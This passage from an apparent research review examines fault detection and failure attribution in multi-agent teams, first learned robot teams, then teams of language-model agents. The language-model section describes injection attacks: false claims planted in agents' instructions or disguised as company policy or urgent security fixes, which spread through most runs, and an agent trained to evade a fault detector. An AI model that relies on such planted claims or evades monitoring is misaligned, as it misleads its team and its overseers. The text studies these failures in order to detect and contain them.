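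They attribute the low precision to training the system on data that was half normal and half bad, then testing it where bad behaviour was rarer. Real faults are much rarer than one step in four, so precision would probably be even lower in the field. They don't report how long detection took.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach in 2023, training their detector only on normal behaviour. Each agent predicts what its teammates will do, using its own observations, then scores what they actually do:

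score = log(predicted probability of the action taken ÷ predicted probability of the likeliest action).

Suppose robot 5 expects robot 4 to drive straight on with probability 0.6, slow down with probability 0.3 and turn with probability 0.1. Driving straight on scores 0, slowing down scores −0.7 and turning scores −1.8. A single unlikely action is weak evidence that robot 4 has failed, so robot 5 averages the scores and raises an alarm if the average falls too low.

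AUC measures the detector's accuracy as the chance that it rates a randomly chosen faulty run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Across four games with teams of three to ten agents and two kinds of attack, AUC was at least 0.96 in seven of eight tests and 0.87 in the other. In a StarCraft II battle with ten agents and up to 150 steps, the detector noticed the attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. It took up to about 20 steps when an attack began partway through the battle.

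Averaging scores over the whole run makes late faults harder to detect. If normal actions score −0.2 on average, faulty ones score −2, and the alarm threshold is −0.5, a fault at the very start sets off the alarm immediately. After 100 normal steps, the alarm takes about 20 faulty steps to go off, and after 1,000, about 200. Averaging over only the most recent steps avoids this, but if the window is too short, random variation causes false alarms unless the operator lowers the threshold, which slows detection again.

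The 2025 version by Kazari and colleagues handles this better and also works for continuous actions such as steering angles. The detector predicts the average action and how much it should vary, then measures how far the real action is from the prediction. At each step, it adds the unexpected part of the deviation to a running total and subtracts a small allowance. It resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so a long normal history cannot hide a new fault.

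The table shows the AUC for three kinds of fault in one agent. "Harm" is the team's loss of reward as a percentage of its loss from the worst-case fault in the same task.

| Task | Worst-case fault: AUC | Random actions: harm, AUC | Slightly altered actions: harm, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five walkers | 0.996 | 66%, 0.995 | 32%, 0.674 |
| Tag | 0.993 | 91%, 0.843 | 31%, 0.653 |
| A more complex chase game | 0.995 | 66%, 0.677 | 27%, 0.884 |
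| Ten pistons moving a ball | 0.999 | 18%, 0.997 | 9%, 0.581 |

The detector that Kazari and colleagues tested measures how unusual an action is, and an unusual action is not always harmful. In the more complex chase game, random actions did two-thirds as much harm as the worst-case fault, but the detector's AUC was only 0.68. In the piston task, random actions did much less harm, and the detector caught them almost perfectly. These results are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that only faults with very limited impact can at least partly escape detection.

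In the 2023 study, five agents had to collect food on a small grid, and the researchers trained a bad agent to avoid detection. It did as much damage as the worst-case fault, but the detector caught it only about 20 per cent of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have overlapped too little for them to predict each other, or that the task may have needed such precise cooperation that a small change could ruin it. Robots that pass within centimetres of each other in a warehouse aisle could have the second problem even without an attacker.

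### From simulated games to real fleets

Worst-case faults exaggerate both the danger to a team and how well detectors work, because the worst-case faults in the table were the most harmful and nearly always the easiest to detect. A worn wheel sensor that shifts a robot's position slightly is probably more like the slightly altered actions, which did less damage but were often much harder to detect. The AUC of 0.99 applies to a rare attack, so an operator who relied on it might miss a common fault.

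False-alarm rates are also difficult to transfer from simulation to deployment, because the simulated runs were short. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in one of every hundred normal runs, each 150 steps long. A robot that makes one decision a second for ten hours takes 36,000 steps, or 240 runs, so its operator should expect two or three false alarms per shift. The operator of a small campus fleet could probably tolerate that, but if each alarm shut down a robot, a large fleet would lose healthy robots throughout the day.

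Delays counted in steps have a similar problem. If a car makes one decision a second, ten steps last ten seconds, and at 30 mph it travels about 130 metres in that time. If it makes ten decisions a second, ten steps last only one second, but successive actions will be more alike and the detector may need more of them.

Scale may be easier to deal with. If every robot has a separate predictor for each teammate, ten robots need 90 predictors and a hundred need 9,900. Kazari and colleagues found in 2025 that observers could share one predictor for each watched agent with almost no loss of accuracy, so a hundred robots would need 100. Sharing works only if the robots have similar kinds of observations. The predictors also learn from thousands of normal runs with fixed policies, so an operator would probably have to retrain them after a software update. Watching a rival company's cars would be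 harder, because the operator wouldn't have their policies or be warned of updates.

In a cascade, it also matters how often a detector flags a healthy teammate, such as a stranded e-puck, before the faulty agent. Kazari and colleagues' false-alarm figures don't show this because they cover only runs where every agent is healthy.

Most of this evidence comes from games, although Kazari and colleagues mention a 2023 study of false sensor readings in a microgrid, a small local power network, where learned agents controlled the voltage. All three detectors ran only in simulation, and the physical tests by Bjerknes and Winfield and by Li and colleagues each used ten small robots indoors. A useful next experiment would gradually weaken one e-puck's motors and record how long its neighbours take to raise an alarm and which robot they flag.

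## Tracing a failure to the first failing agent in learned teams

A detector that watches individual agents can report that robots 1, 3 and 7 are all behaving oddly, but not which of them started it. Shefin and colleagues call that agent Patient-0, after the first case in an epidemic, and look for it in two steps. A first-alarm test checks each agent separately and picks the one that becomes unstable earliest. A traceback then uses the critic to work out whether another agent made it unstable. On simulated teams of three and five agents, the two steps together correctly identified Patient-0 88 to 99 per cent of the time. Most of that accuracy came from the first-alarm test, and one result suggests that the traceback may sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

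### The first alarm

The first-alarm test measures how unpredictably an agent's policy would respond to a small change in what the agent observes. Let *o* be the observation and a* the action that the policy π currently rates likeliest. The cost is

J(o) = −log π(a* | o),

which is zero if the policy is certain of a* and grows as it becomes less certain. The test changes the observation by a small amount η, keeps a* fixed, and compares the new cost with a straight-line prediction from the slope of J:

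remainder = J(o + η) − [J(o) + J′(o)η] ≈ ½J″(o)η².

The remainder is the part of the change that the slope doesn't account for, so it measures the curvature, J″. Real observations have many components, and the test measures curvature in only one direction, which takes much less computation than finding every second derivative.

Suppose robot 5 has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and *o* is how many more metres of room there are on the left. Its policy chooses left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−ko)), where k sets how sharply it switches between sides. When *o* is positive, left is the more likely choice and the curvature is k²p(1 − p). With a sharp policy (k = 5) and 0.1 metres more room on the left, p is 0.62 and the curvature is about 5.9. With a gentler policy (k = 1) and 3 metres more room, p is 0.95 and the curvature is about 0.045. Changing the observation by 0.1 metres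 leaves a remainder of 0.028 for the sharp policy and 0.0002 for the gentle one.

Curvature can be high without a fault. The sharp policy's curvature is below 0.00001 when the left gap is three metres larger than the right, but it rises to nearly 6 whenever the two gaps are almost equal, which could happen to a healthy robot many times a day. Shefin and colleagues therefore record the normal range of each agent's remainder in fault-free runs, and flag an agent when its remainder goes well outside that range.

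The paper doesn't say how far from the mean a value must be to raise an alarm. The test comes from *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023), which sets the threshold as a number of standard deviations from the mean, chosen to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. It reports results for a rate of 1 per cent. That would be much too high for finding Patient-0, because a single false alarm before the real fault is enough to make the first-alarm test pick the wrong agent. Five agents observed for 20 steps give 100 chances of a false alarm, so if the chances were independent, 63 per cent of healthy runs would contain at least one.

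Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen designed the test for single agents playing Atari games while an attacker altered the screen image. Their theory assumes that the attacker searched for a harmful image, and it predicts that the cost function will show less negative curvature there than at normal images. In a team with a faulty member, the observations that the other agents receive don't come from such a search, so the theory doesn't apply. The evidence for using the test on teams is experimental.

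The test can also miss a fault. An agent that is confidently wrong has low curvature, just like one that is confidently right. Shefin and colleagues also simulated faults by replacing an agent's chosen action with a harmful one, without changing its policy. The attacked agent's curvature changes only after the harmful action has affected what that agent observes, and by then the test may already have flagged a more sensitive teammate.

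### Following the alarm upstream

To look for a source, the traceback has to estimate how much agent j's actions matter to agent i. Shefin and colleagues turn the critic's estimate of agent i's future reward, Qᵢ, into a cost, Lᵢ = −Qᵢ, and differentiate it with respect to agent j's action:

g = ∂Lᵢ/∂aⱼ, H = ∂²Lᵢ/∂aⱼ², D = gᵀHg.

The length of g, written G, is how steeply agent i's cost rises when agent j's action changes in the worst direction. The curvature in that direction is κ = D/G², so D and κ have the same sign. A deviation of size ε in that direction changes the cost by about

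Gε + ½κε².

If G is 2 and ε is 0.5, the predicted rise in cost is 1 using the slope alone, 1.375 with a curvature of 3, and 0.625 with a curvature of −3. Shefin and colleagues call a positive D "accelerating influence" because the harm grows faster than the deviation.

Unlike a gain above 1 in a line of cars, a positive D does not mean that the deviation grows from one agent to the next. It can occur even where the slope is so small that agent j barely matters. A positive D may also be common in healthy teams. If training has worked and the agents share a reward, their normal actions should lie near the lowest point of the cost, where the curvature is usually positive.

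The traceback starts from the agent that raised the first alarm and gives every other agent a score:

score(j → i) = Σ wₜ × [1 if D > 0, otherwise 0] × |remainderⱼ − its normal value|,

where the sum runs over a short window of steps before the alarm and the weight wₜ is larger for recent steps. The critic only decides which steps count. The size of the score comes from agent j's own instability, as measured by the first-alarm test.

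Suppose agent 1 raises an alarm and the weights for the last three steps are 1, ½ and ¼, starting with the latest. Agent 3's remainder was 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 away from normal, and D was positive each time, so its score is 0.65. Agent 0's remainder was 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 away from normal, but D was negative at the latest step, so only the two earlier steps count and its score is 0.175. The traceback moves to agent 3 and then looks for what was driving it. It stops when the highest score is negligible or belongs to an agent already in the chain. If the cut-off for "negligible" is too low, the traceback can go past the true source and wrongly identify a healthy agent as the source.

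Two passages in the paper contradict this procedure. One describes the traceback as weighting steps by the strength of the influence, but the published algorithm does not use G. The other defines g and H using Qᵢ instead of −Qᵢ, which reverses the sign of D, so an engineer who followed it would count only the steps where influence was weakening. The public code should settle both points.

The derivatives require a critic that takes actions as input and changes smoothly with them. MADDPG, one of the two training methods in the experiments, gives each agent such a critic. The critic in the other method, HATRPO, scores only situations, so HATRPO teams needed a substitute. Choices such as which enemy to attack have no values in between, so the researchers temporarily treated them as blends of the available options. The critic may never have been trained on such blends, so its derivatives there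 may be unreliable.

### A false first alarm

Shefin and colleagues illustrate the traceback with a run of Simple Spread, a navigation game in which agents share a reward for moving close to landmarks. The run used five agents trained with MADDPG. The researchers attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but agent 1 raised the first alarm, at step 7. Agents 0 and 2 had become less stable without crossing their thresholds, and agent 3's own readings stayed fairly flat during the attack. An investigator who trusted the first alarm would have examined agent 1, which had nothing wrong with it.

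Agents 0, 2 and 3 all strongly influenced agent 1 just before the alarm. The traceback used the five steps up to the alarm (steps 3 to 7) and correctly identified agent 3 as the source. This result is slightly puzzling because the published formula scores agents by their own instability, and agent 3 showed little. Perhaps agents 0 and 2 were mostly unstable at steps when D was negative, or perhaps the code does take G into account.

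Shefin and colleagues display the results as a contagion graph, in which points represent agents and arrows show which agents influenced which others. Each agent's label shows how long the agent stayed unstable, and each arrow's label gives the average G and the percentage of steps on which G was high and D was positive. To keep the graph readable, they suggest dropping any arrow whose score is less than half that of the strongest arrow into the same agent.

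The formal definition of the graph would leave out the most important arrow in this example, the one from agent 3 to agent 1. It allows an arrow from agent j to agent i only if agent j raised its alarm no later than agent i did, and agent 3 had not raised an alarm when agent 1 did. The published figure includes the arrow because it uses the last five steps before each alarm, whether or not the influencing agent has raised one.

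### How often the answer is right

The experiments used 500 episodes of Simple Spread with three agents, 500 with five agents, and 100 episodes of a StarCraft II battle between two teams of three. In each episode, the researchers made agents take harmful actions at chosen moments. The last column below is a separate calculation of what the final accuracy would have been if the traceback had fixed the stated share of wrong first alarms and left every correct one unchanged.

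| Team | Training | First alarm right | Wrong first alarms corrected | Final answer right | Expected final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
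| StarCraft II, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| StarCraft II, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

The expected and reported figures agree closely in five rows but differ by seven percentage points in the StarCraft II test with MADDPG. The first alarm there was wrong in 16 per cent of cases, and correcting 70.8 per cent of those should have raised accuracy by 11.3 points, but it rose by only 4.2.

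One explanation is that the traceback also overturned right answers. It would have had to overturn about one in twelve of them, and it would have been right at most 61 per cent of the time when it disagreed with the first alarm. Another explanation is that the correction rate covers only some of the errors. Shefin and colleagues calculate it for cases in which a downstream agent raised the first alarm, and the figures fit if those cases make up only about 6 of the 16 points of error. The other 10 might be cases in which no agent raised an alarm. A misprint is also possible.

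Under either of the first two explanations, the traceback removed a net 26 per cent of the errors, far less than the correction rate suggests. After a real accident, nobody knows whether the first alarm was correct, so investigators would need to know how often the traceback overturns a correct answer, which the paper does not report.

Team size fits the correction rates better than tight coupling between the soldiers, which is how Shefin and colleagues explain the high rates in StarCraft II. The rate was 67 to 71 per cent for teams of three in both games, and 40 to 49 per cent for teams of five. If the first alarm is wrong, a team of three has two remaining suspects, so a guess is right half the time, while a team of five has four, so a guess is right a quarter of the time. The traceback did better than guessing in every test, and relative to guessing, its results with five agents are at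 least as impressive as those with three.

Some figures in the paper's text do not match its tables. The top correction rate in StarCraft II is 76.9 per cent in the text but 70.8 per cent in the table. According to the text, the traceback added 4.7 to 8.2 points for MADDPG teams, but the table lists 2.9 to 4.7. The text may describe an earlier set of results.

The results are also less precise than they look. No whole number of episodes out of 100 gives 88.2 per cent, so the percentages must be based on several attacks per episode. Attacks on the same episode share starting conditions, so they are probably not independent. If all the attacks together contain only as much information as 100 independent tests, the true accuracy could be from about 80 to 93 per cent.

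A more serious gap is that the experiments don't compare the method with any other. Shefin and colleagues explain that earlier detectors, including those by Lischke's and Kazari's teams, flag abnormal behaviour without trying to find its source. But Kazari and colleagues' detectors score each agent separately, so the first agent they flag could have served as a simple guess at Patient-0. An ordinary log might have worked even better. Because the researchers overrode the attacked agent's choice, comparing the action it took with the one its policy recommended should reveal the fault immediately. That check would miss a worn wheel sensor, which makes a policy respond correctly to bad data, but the experiments still don't show that investigators need the critic to find the kind of fault tested.

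### Testing the influence scores

In their paired tests of equally harmful actions, Shefin and colleagues counted a moment as sensitive if G was high and D was positive, and as robust if G was low and D was zero or negative. The table shows, for each of three measures, the percentage of pairs in which the action at the sensitive moment had the larger effect. Chance is 50 per cent.

| Team | Training | Teammate unstable for longer | Larger loss of team reward | Larger loss in critic's estimate |
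|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 77.7% | 48.4% | 51.2% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 74.0% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 71.3% | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 82.4% | 56.6% | 72.1% |
| StarCraft II, 3 agents | MADDPG | 54.5% | 47.7% | 53.2% |
| StarCraft II, 3 agents | HATRPO | 59.7% | 52.7% | 45.7% |

The Simple Spread results are good evidence that the critic's derivatives carry information about which agents can destabilise which others. The critic was not used to measure instability, so its agreement with those measurements is not circular. Instability beats the other two measures by 20 points or more in only five of the twelve comparisons, not in most cases as Shefin and colleagues say.

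The 54.5 per cent for StarCraft II is weak evidence. It comes from 600 pairs of actions, and if they were independent, chance would produce a result at least that far from 50 per cent about 3 per cent of the time. But six pairs came from each episode, so they probably weren't independent, and the result could easily be due to chance.

The last column shows that, in the MADDPG teams, the critic's estimate of a teammate's future reward fell further after a bad action at the chosen moments only 50 to 53 per cent of the time. This is odd because the method chooses moments when that estimate depends strongly on the attacked agent's action. The comparison may cover too long a period to show a brief fall. The slope may also be a poor guide to the effect of an action as extreme as the worst one available, since it describes small changes.

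The experiment changes G and D together, so it cannot show whether D adds anything. A high G alone might identify the sensitive moments just as well. Repeating the test with G held constant would show whether the second derivatives are worth computing.

### Slow faults, multiple faults and larger teams

In the experiments, the researchers caused every fault and knew exactly when it began. The traceback examined only the last few steps before the first alarm, which was enough because the harmful actions had just happened. On the invented campus, robot 4's position drifted slowly before anything went wrong. If a robot makes one decision a second, a five-step window covers five seconds and would miss most of that drift. A longer window might include it, but would also include more unrelated disturbances. Shefin and colleagues recommend a longer window when the critic's derivatives are noisy,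 and say that sensitivity to the choice of window and thresholds is one of the method's limitations.

Because the method assumes a single source, the traceback returns only one chain of causes even if two robots develop faults independently, and the second fault may go unrepaired. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of teams of language-model agents, argues that one failed run can have several plausible explanations and that a tool should return all of them with reasons.

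When agents influence each other, it can be impossible to identify which one failed first, even if the failure has a single source. *Finding Patient Zero* (2020), a study of how infections spread through networks, derives upper limits on how often any algorithm can find the first case when the network contains loops. Robot teams contain many loops because robots react to one another. The limits assume that investigators see only snapshots of who is infected, so an operator with synchronised records of every step could do better. An operator with records from only part of the fleet might face similar limits.

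The traceback's performance with dozens of agents is unknown. The main problem is probably that more agents mean more chances of a false first alarm and more candidates for the traceback to choose from. Comparing every agent with every other also takes more computing power as the team grows, but this is less of a concern because most robots in a large fleet are too far apart to affect each other, and the analysis can run overnight.

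Later work has tested larger systems, though on a simpler task. In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) simulated grids of 25 and 100 junctions, each with an agent controlling its traffic lights, and made 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the agents faulty. The detector combines a summary of each agent's behaviour with data on which neighbours' information that agent uses. In the 100-junction grid with 10 per cent of agents faulty, its AUC was 0.982 for two kinds of fault, including one that kept a junction's lights on a single setting. In the 25-junction grid, its AUC was 0.843 when faulty agents saw inverted traffic data. Unlike Shefin and colleagues, Murimi planned comparisons with simple alternatives, such as blaming the agents with the lowest rewards.

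Murimi's detector can handle several faults at once, but it doesn't identify which agent failed first or how the failure spread. It was also given the percentage of faulty agents in advance, so it could stop after flagging the right number. An investigator wouldn't have that information, and would need it to decide whether it's safe to assume a single source.

### Sharing out responsibility

Other research on explaining learned teams has different aims. Boggess, Kraus and Feng, in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise how agents order their tasks and cooperate, and answer users' questions about their behaviour. A more common approach is to measure how much each agent contributed to a result using the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. For agent i in a team of n, it is

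φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over every group that excludes agent i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is the result that group would achieve. In other words, it is the average difference agent i makes when the agents join one at a time, over every possible order.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies this to two automated cars that collide at a snowy junction after neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have had a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop and the second a 60 per cent chance. They crash only if both fail to stop, so the probability of a crash is 12 per cent if both brake, 20 per cent if only the first does, 60 per cent if only the second does, and 100 per cent if neither does.

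The first car's decision not to brake adds 48 points to the risk if the second car brakes and 80 if it doesn't, an average of 64. The second car's decision adds 8 points if the first car brakes and 40 if it doesn't, an average of 24. The remaining 12 points are risk that neither car could have avoided. The first car gets the larger share because braking was more likely to work for it. An insurer might find these shares useful, but they don't show where a failure began, and in this example neither car failed first.

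The Shapley value does have an advantage over simpler tests when a crash requires two mistakes, because it divides the effect between them. Correcting either mistake prevents the crash, so a test that changes one thing at a time makes each look fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which analyses failures of language-model agents, points out that the two effects then add up to about twice the real one.

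For learned teams, the usual way of estimating Shapley values has two serious drawbacks. The first is computing time. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) estimated the values by replaying games with some agents missing, which took between one and ten hours for five agents on a desktop processor, depending on the number of samples. More importantly, the results are averages over many games, and Heuillet and colleagues say that they cannot explain a single run, as an accident investigator needs to do. The method is better at finding an agent that consistently contributes little. In an apple-picking game with six agents, it showed that one contributed almost nothing, and removing that agent left the team's reward unchanged at about 450.

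The values also depend on what replaces the missing agent. Heuillet and colleagues tried both a motionless agent and one that acted at random, and in the apple game the resulting values differed by an average of 73 units of reward. Neither substitute is neutral in a cascade among robots. A motionless robot, for example, can block a path and cause the failure under investigation.

Some newer work does analyse single runs. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a clinician and an AI assistant treated a patient with sepsis and the treatment failed. They estimated that the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had overruled the assistant at step 10. About 46 per cent of the effect of overruling it came from how the clinician and the assistant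 would have acted afterwards, and the rest from direct changes in the patient's condition. In a warehouse, a similar analysis could separate the harm a stopped robot did by blocking an aisle from the harm its neighbours did by reacting badly.

Working out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently requires a causal model of the whole system. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain that two models can fit the same recordings equally well and still predict different outcomes, so the answer depends on assumptions that can't be tested against the recordings. The investigator must also choose which action to change. A traceback like that of Shefin and colleagues could suggest candidates, and replaying the run without each candidate's error would help check whether the traceback had identified the right agent.

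## Cascades and failure attribution in teams of language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents offer some of the best evidence on failure attribution, because they leave logs that a person can read. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do next. Agents in a team usually cooperate by sending each other text. One might plan a task, another search the web and a third check the answer. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that testing and debugging should start from the record of an agent's reasoning, tool use and results, because many failures are visible nowhere else. Unlike with 500 drones, researchers can also make such a team fail and rerun it without endangering anyone.

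The experiments use tasks such as web research, mathematics and programming, not driving or military planning. Their results should carry over best to language models that plan for machines, such as one that assigns deliveries to the campus robots, because these models also pass on their mistakes as text. The results are less informative about robots that affect each other by blocking a path.

### How a false claim spreads

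Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false statement in a team of agents and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six software frameworks they tested, every agent ended up using it, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance agent.

This overstates the danger from ordinary mistakes, because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which language models learn to obey. When they inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely spoiled the final result, although in one framework, MetaGPT, it did so in 47 per cent of runs on multi-step logic and calculation problems. When the same kind of claim included a phrase such as "per company policy", or was presented as an urgent security fix, it spoiled 77 to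 100 per cent of runs in five frameworks and 32 to 52 per cent in the sixth, CrewAI. Honest mistakes lack this false framing, but language models often state them as confidently as facts, so they probably spread more often than the bare claims and less often than the framed ones.

Xie and colleagues model the spread with sᵢ, the probability that agent i relies on the false claim. It changes each round as

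sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one message passes on the claim, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. While few agents rely on the claim, it grows if

βρ > δ,

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how much the connections multiply whatever circulates through them. The condition works like R = 1 in the branching model.

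If each of five agents reads the other four, ρ is 4. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to a network of this kind. These values would multiply the expected number of misled agents by about 2.5 in the first round. For scepticism alone to prevent growth, each agent would have to accept at most one in 160 of the false messages it received.

The condition is a poor safety check for a chain. If each agent reads only the one before it, nothing circulates, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts no growth however high β is. But a false claim can still pass down the whole chain. At least one of the two chain-shaped frameworks was among the five in which every agent used the notice. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. They fitted β and δ to the same curves that the model then reproduced, so the close match shows that the formula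 can describe the spread but doesn't show that it can forecast it.

How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. In two frameworks that route everything through a supervisor, an error from the supervisor reached every agent, while one from a worker reached only 10 to 16 per cent of agents. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, hierarchical teams lost 5.5 per cent of their performance when researchers made agents faulty, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent for two other structures. A hierarchy can therefore do well on average and still depend heavily on one agent.

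Errors also spread through shared files, without any message between agents. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when they started from a corrected copy of the program, but only 36.5 per cent when they started from the results of earlier repairs.

### Blocking false claims between agents

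Xie and colleagues also built a governance layer, software that intercepts each message before the next agent reads it. It splits the message into claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. It blocks any claim that contradicts the record and returns it to the sender for correction. If a claim is unconfirmed, the layer either passes it on with a warning or checks it against outside evidence, depending on how strict the operator wants the layer to be.

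The table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and their number largely determines the cost.

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent checks its own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
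| Governance layer, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Governance layer, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Governance layer, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| A guard that checks message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail and the route guard kept out most false claims, but they usually prevented the team from finishing its work. The governance layer did far better on average, but some of its results were weak. In LangGraph, for example, its fastest setting stopped only 58 per cent of the claims that cited company policy.

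Detection barely helped without blocking. When the researchers left the checks running but stopped them from blocking messages, 3 per cent of results were clean, compared with 2 per cent with no defence.

Self-checking may be weak because language models are bad at recognising their own mistakes. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers changed only the apparent source of a wrong claim. Models flagged the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own reasoning.

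The governance layer took two or three minutes. An operator could wait that long when planning tomorrow's deliveries, but not when a robot has to brake. The layer also checked claims against a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built. A warehouse would need an equally reliable source of facts about which aisles are clear, and the robots are often wrong about this.

The same software can reconstruct from old logs which agent first made a claim and which agents later relied on it. That would make it a forensic tool, but Xie and colleagues measured how well it contains errors, not how often it identifies the correct origin.

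### Kinds of failure

The best-known list of failures in these teams is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven frameworks. It has 14 failure modes in three groups. The first is system design issues, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes as including agents that break their role specifications and tasks with no clear stopping point. The second is misalignment between agents, such as ignoring what another agent has said. The third is poor verification of intermediate or final results.

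Cemri and colleagues derived the 14 modes from 150 traces and used a language model to label the full set. Most operators will have fewer traces than that. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which sorted 3,211 failed runs with a different taxonomy, suggests how much a small sample misses. Fifty runs revealed every broad category and 81 per cent of the detailed ones, but it took 2,000 runs to reach 99 per cent.

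A forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) produced a cascade without anyone planting a fault. The agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. Under MAST, this would count as inadequate checking. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, considers misalignment between agents the hardest group of failures to fix, because better instructions don't help an agent work out what its teammates need to know.

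Labelling an error in a failed run does not establish that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own runs and found repeated steps in 71 per cent of failed runs with one model, but also in 59 per cent of successful ones. Incorrect verification distinguished the two groups better, appearing in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) found errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves in 54 per cent of successful runs and 75 per cent of failed ones. An investigator will therefore usually find mistakes in a failed run, whether or not they mattered.

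The frequency of a label can also reflect what researchers chose to test. In one collection of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9 per cent of successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6 per cent of the tasks they could classify used that route, so the first figure does not show that the route is especially vulnerable.

Fault injection avoids much of this uncertainty, and it produces faults that, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out, are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three kinds of team. They did it in three ways:

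- They changed the agents' instructions, for example by telling one agent to accept everything another said as absolute truth.
- They intercepted an agent's output and rewrote it, for example by replacing a fact with a plausible falsehood or deleting part of the conversation history.
- They redirected or duplicated messages without changing their content, so that an agent received its own message back or many copies of the same one.

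Teams that worked in a loop, returning to earlier work and revising it, neutralised more than 40 per cent of the faults that caused catastrophic collapse in teams that worked straight through from start to finish. More capable language models did not always help. They reasoned better but were more vulnerable to corrupted instructions because they followed them more strictly.

One of the contradictory instructions injected as faults may not be contradictory. The instruction was to give orders over $100 a 10 per cent discount that must not exceed $5. Jia and colleagues treat this as impossible to satisfy, but a shop assistant might reasonably read it as a flat $5 off.

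### What counts as the cause

To score an attribution tool, researchers must first decide what counts as the right answer. Many use the decisive error, which *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure.

Suppose the campus operator uses language-model agents to plan deliveries. At step 3, a map agent reports that a closed footbridge is open. At step 6, a battery agent reports twice the robot's actual charge. The robot sets out for the bridge, and its battery runs out on the way. Both mistakes are serious, but neither is a decisive error, because correcting one would still have left the other to stop the robot.

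When no single correction can reverse a failure, Wang and colleagues choose the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. This works if one correction gets the parcel closer to its destination. But if the delivery can only succeed or fail, neither correction alone helps, and the rule produces a tie.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. In the campus case, that would be the map agent's report at step 3, if no later agent would have checked it. If an agent responsible for catching the mistake missed it, they blame that agent. This helps a developer who wants to know what to repair, but in a cascade it identifies the last missed chance to stop the failure, which may be several agents away from where the failure began.

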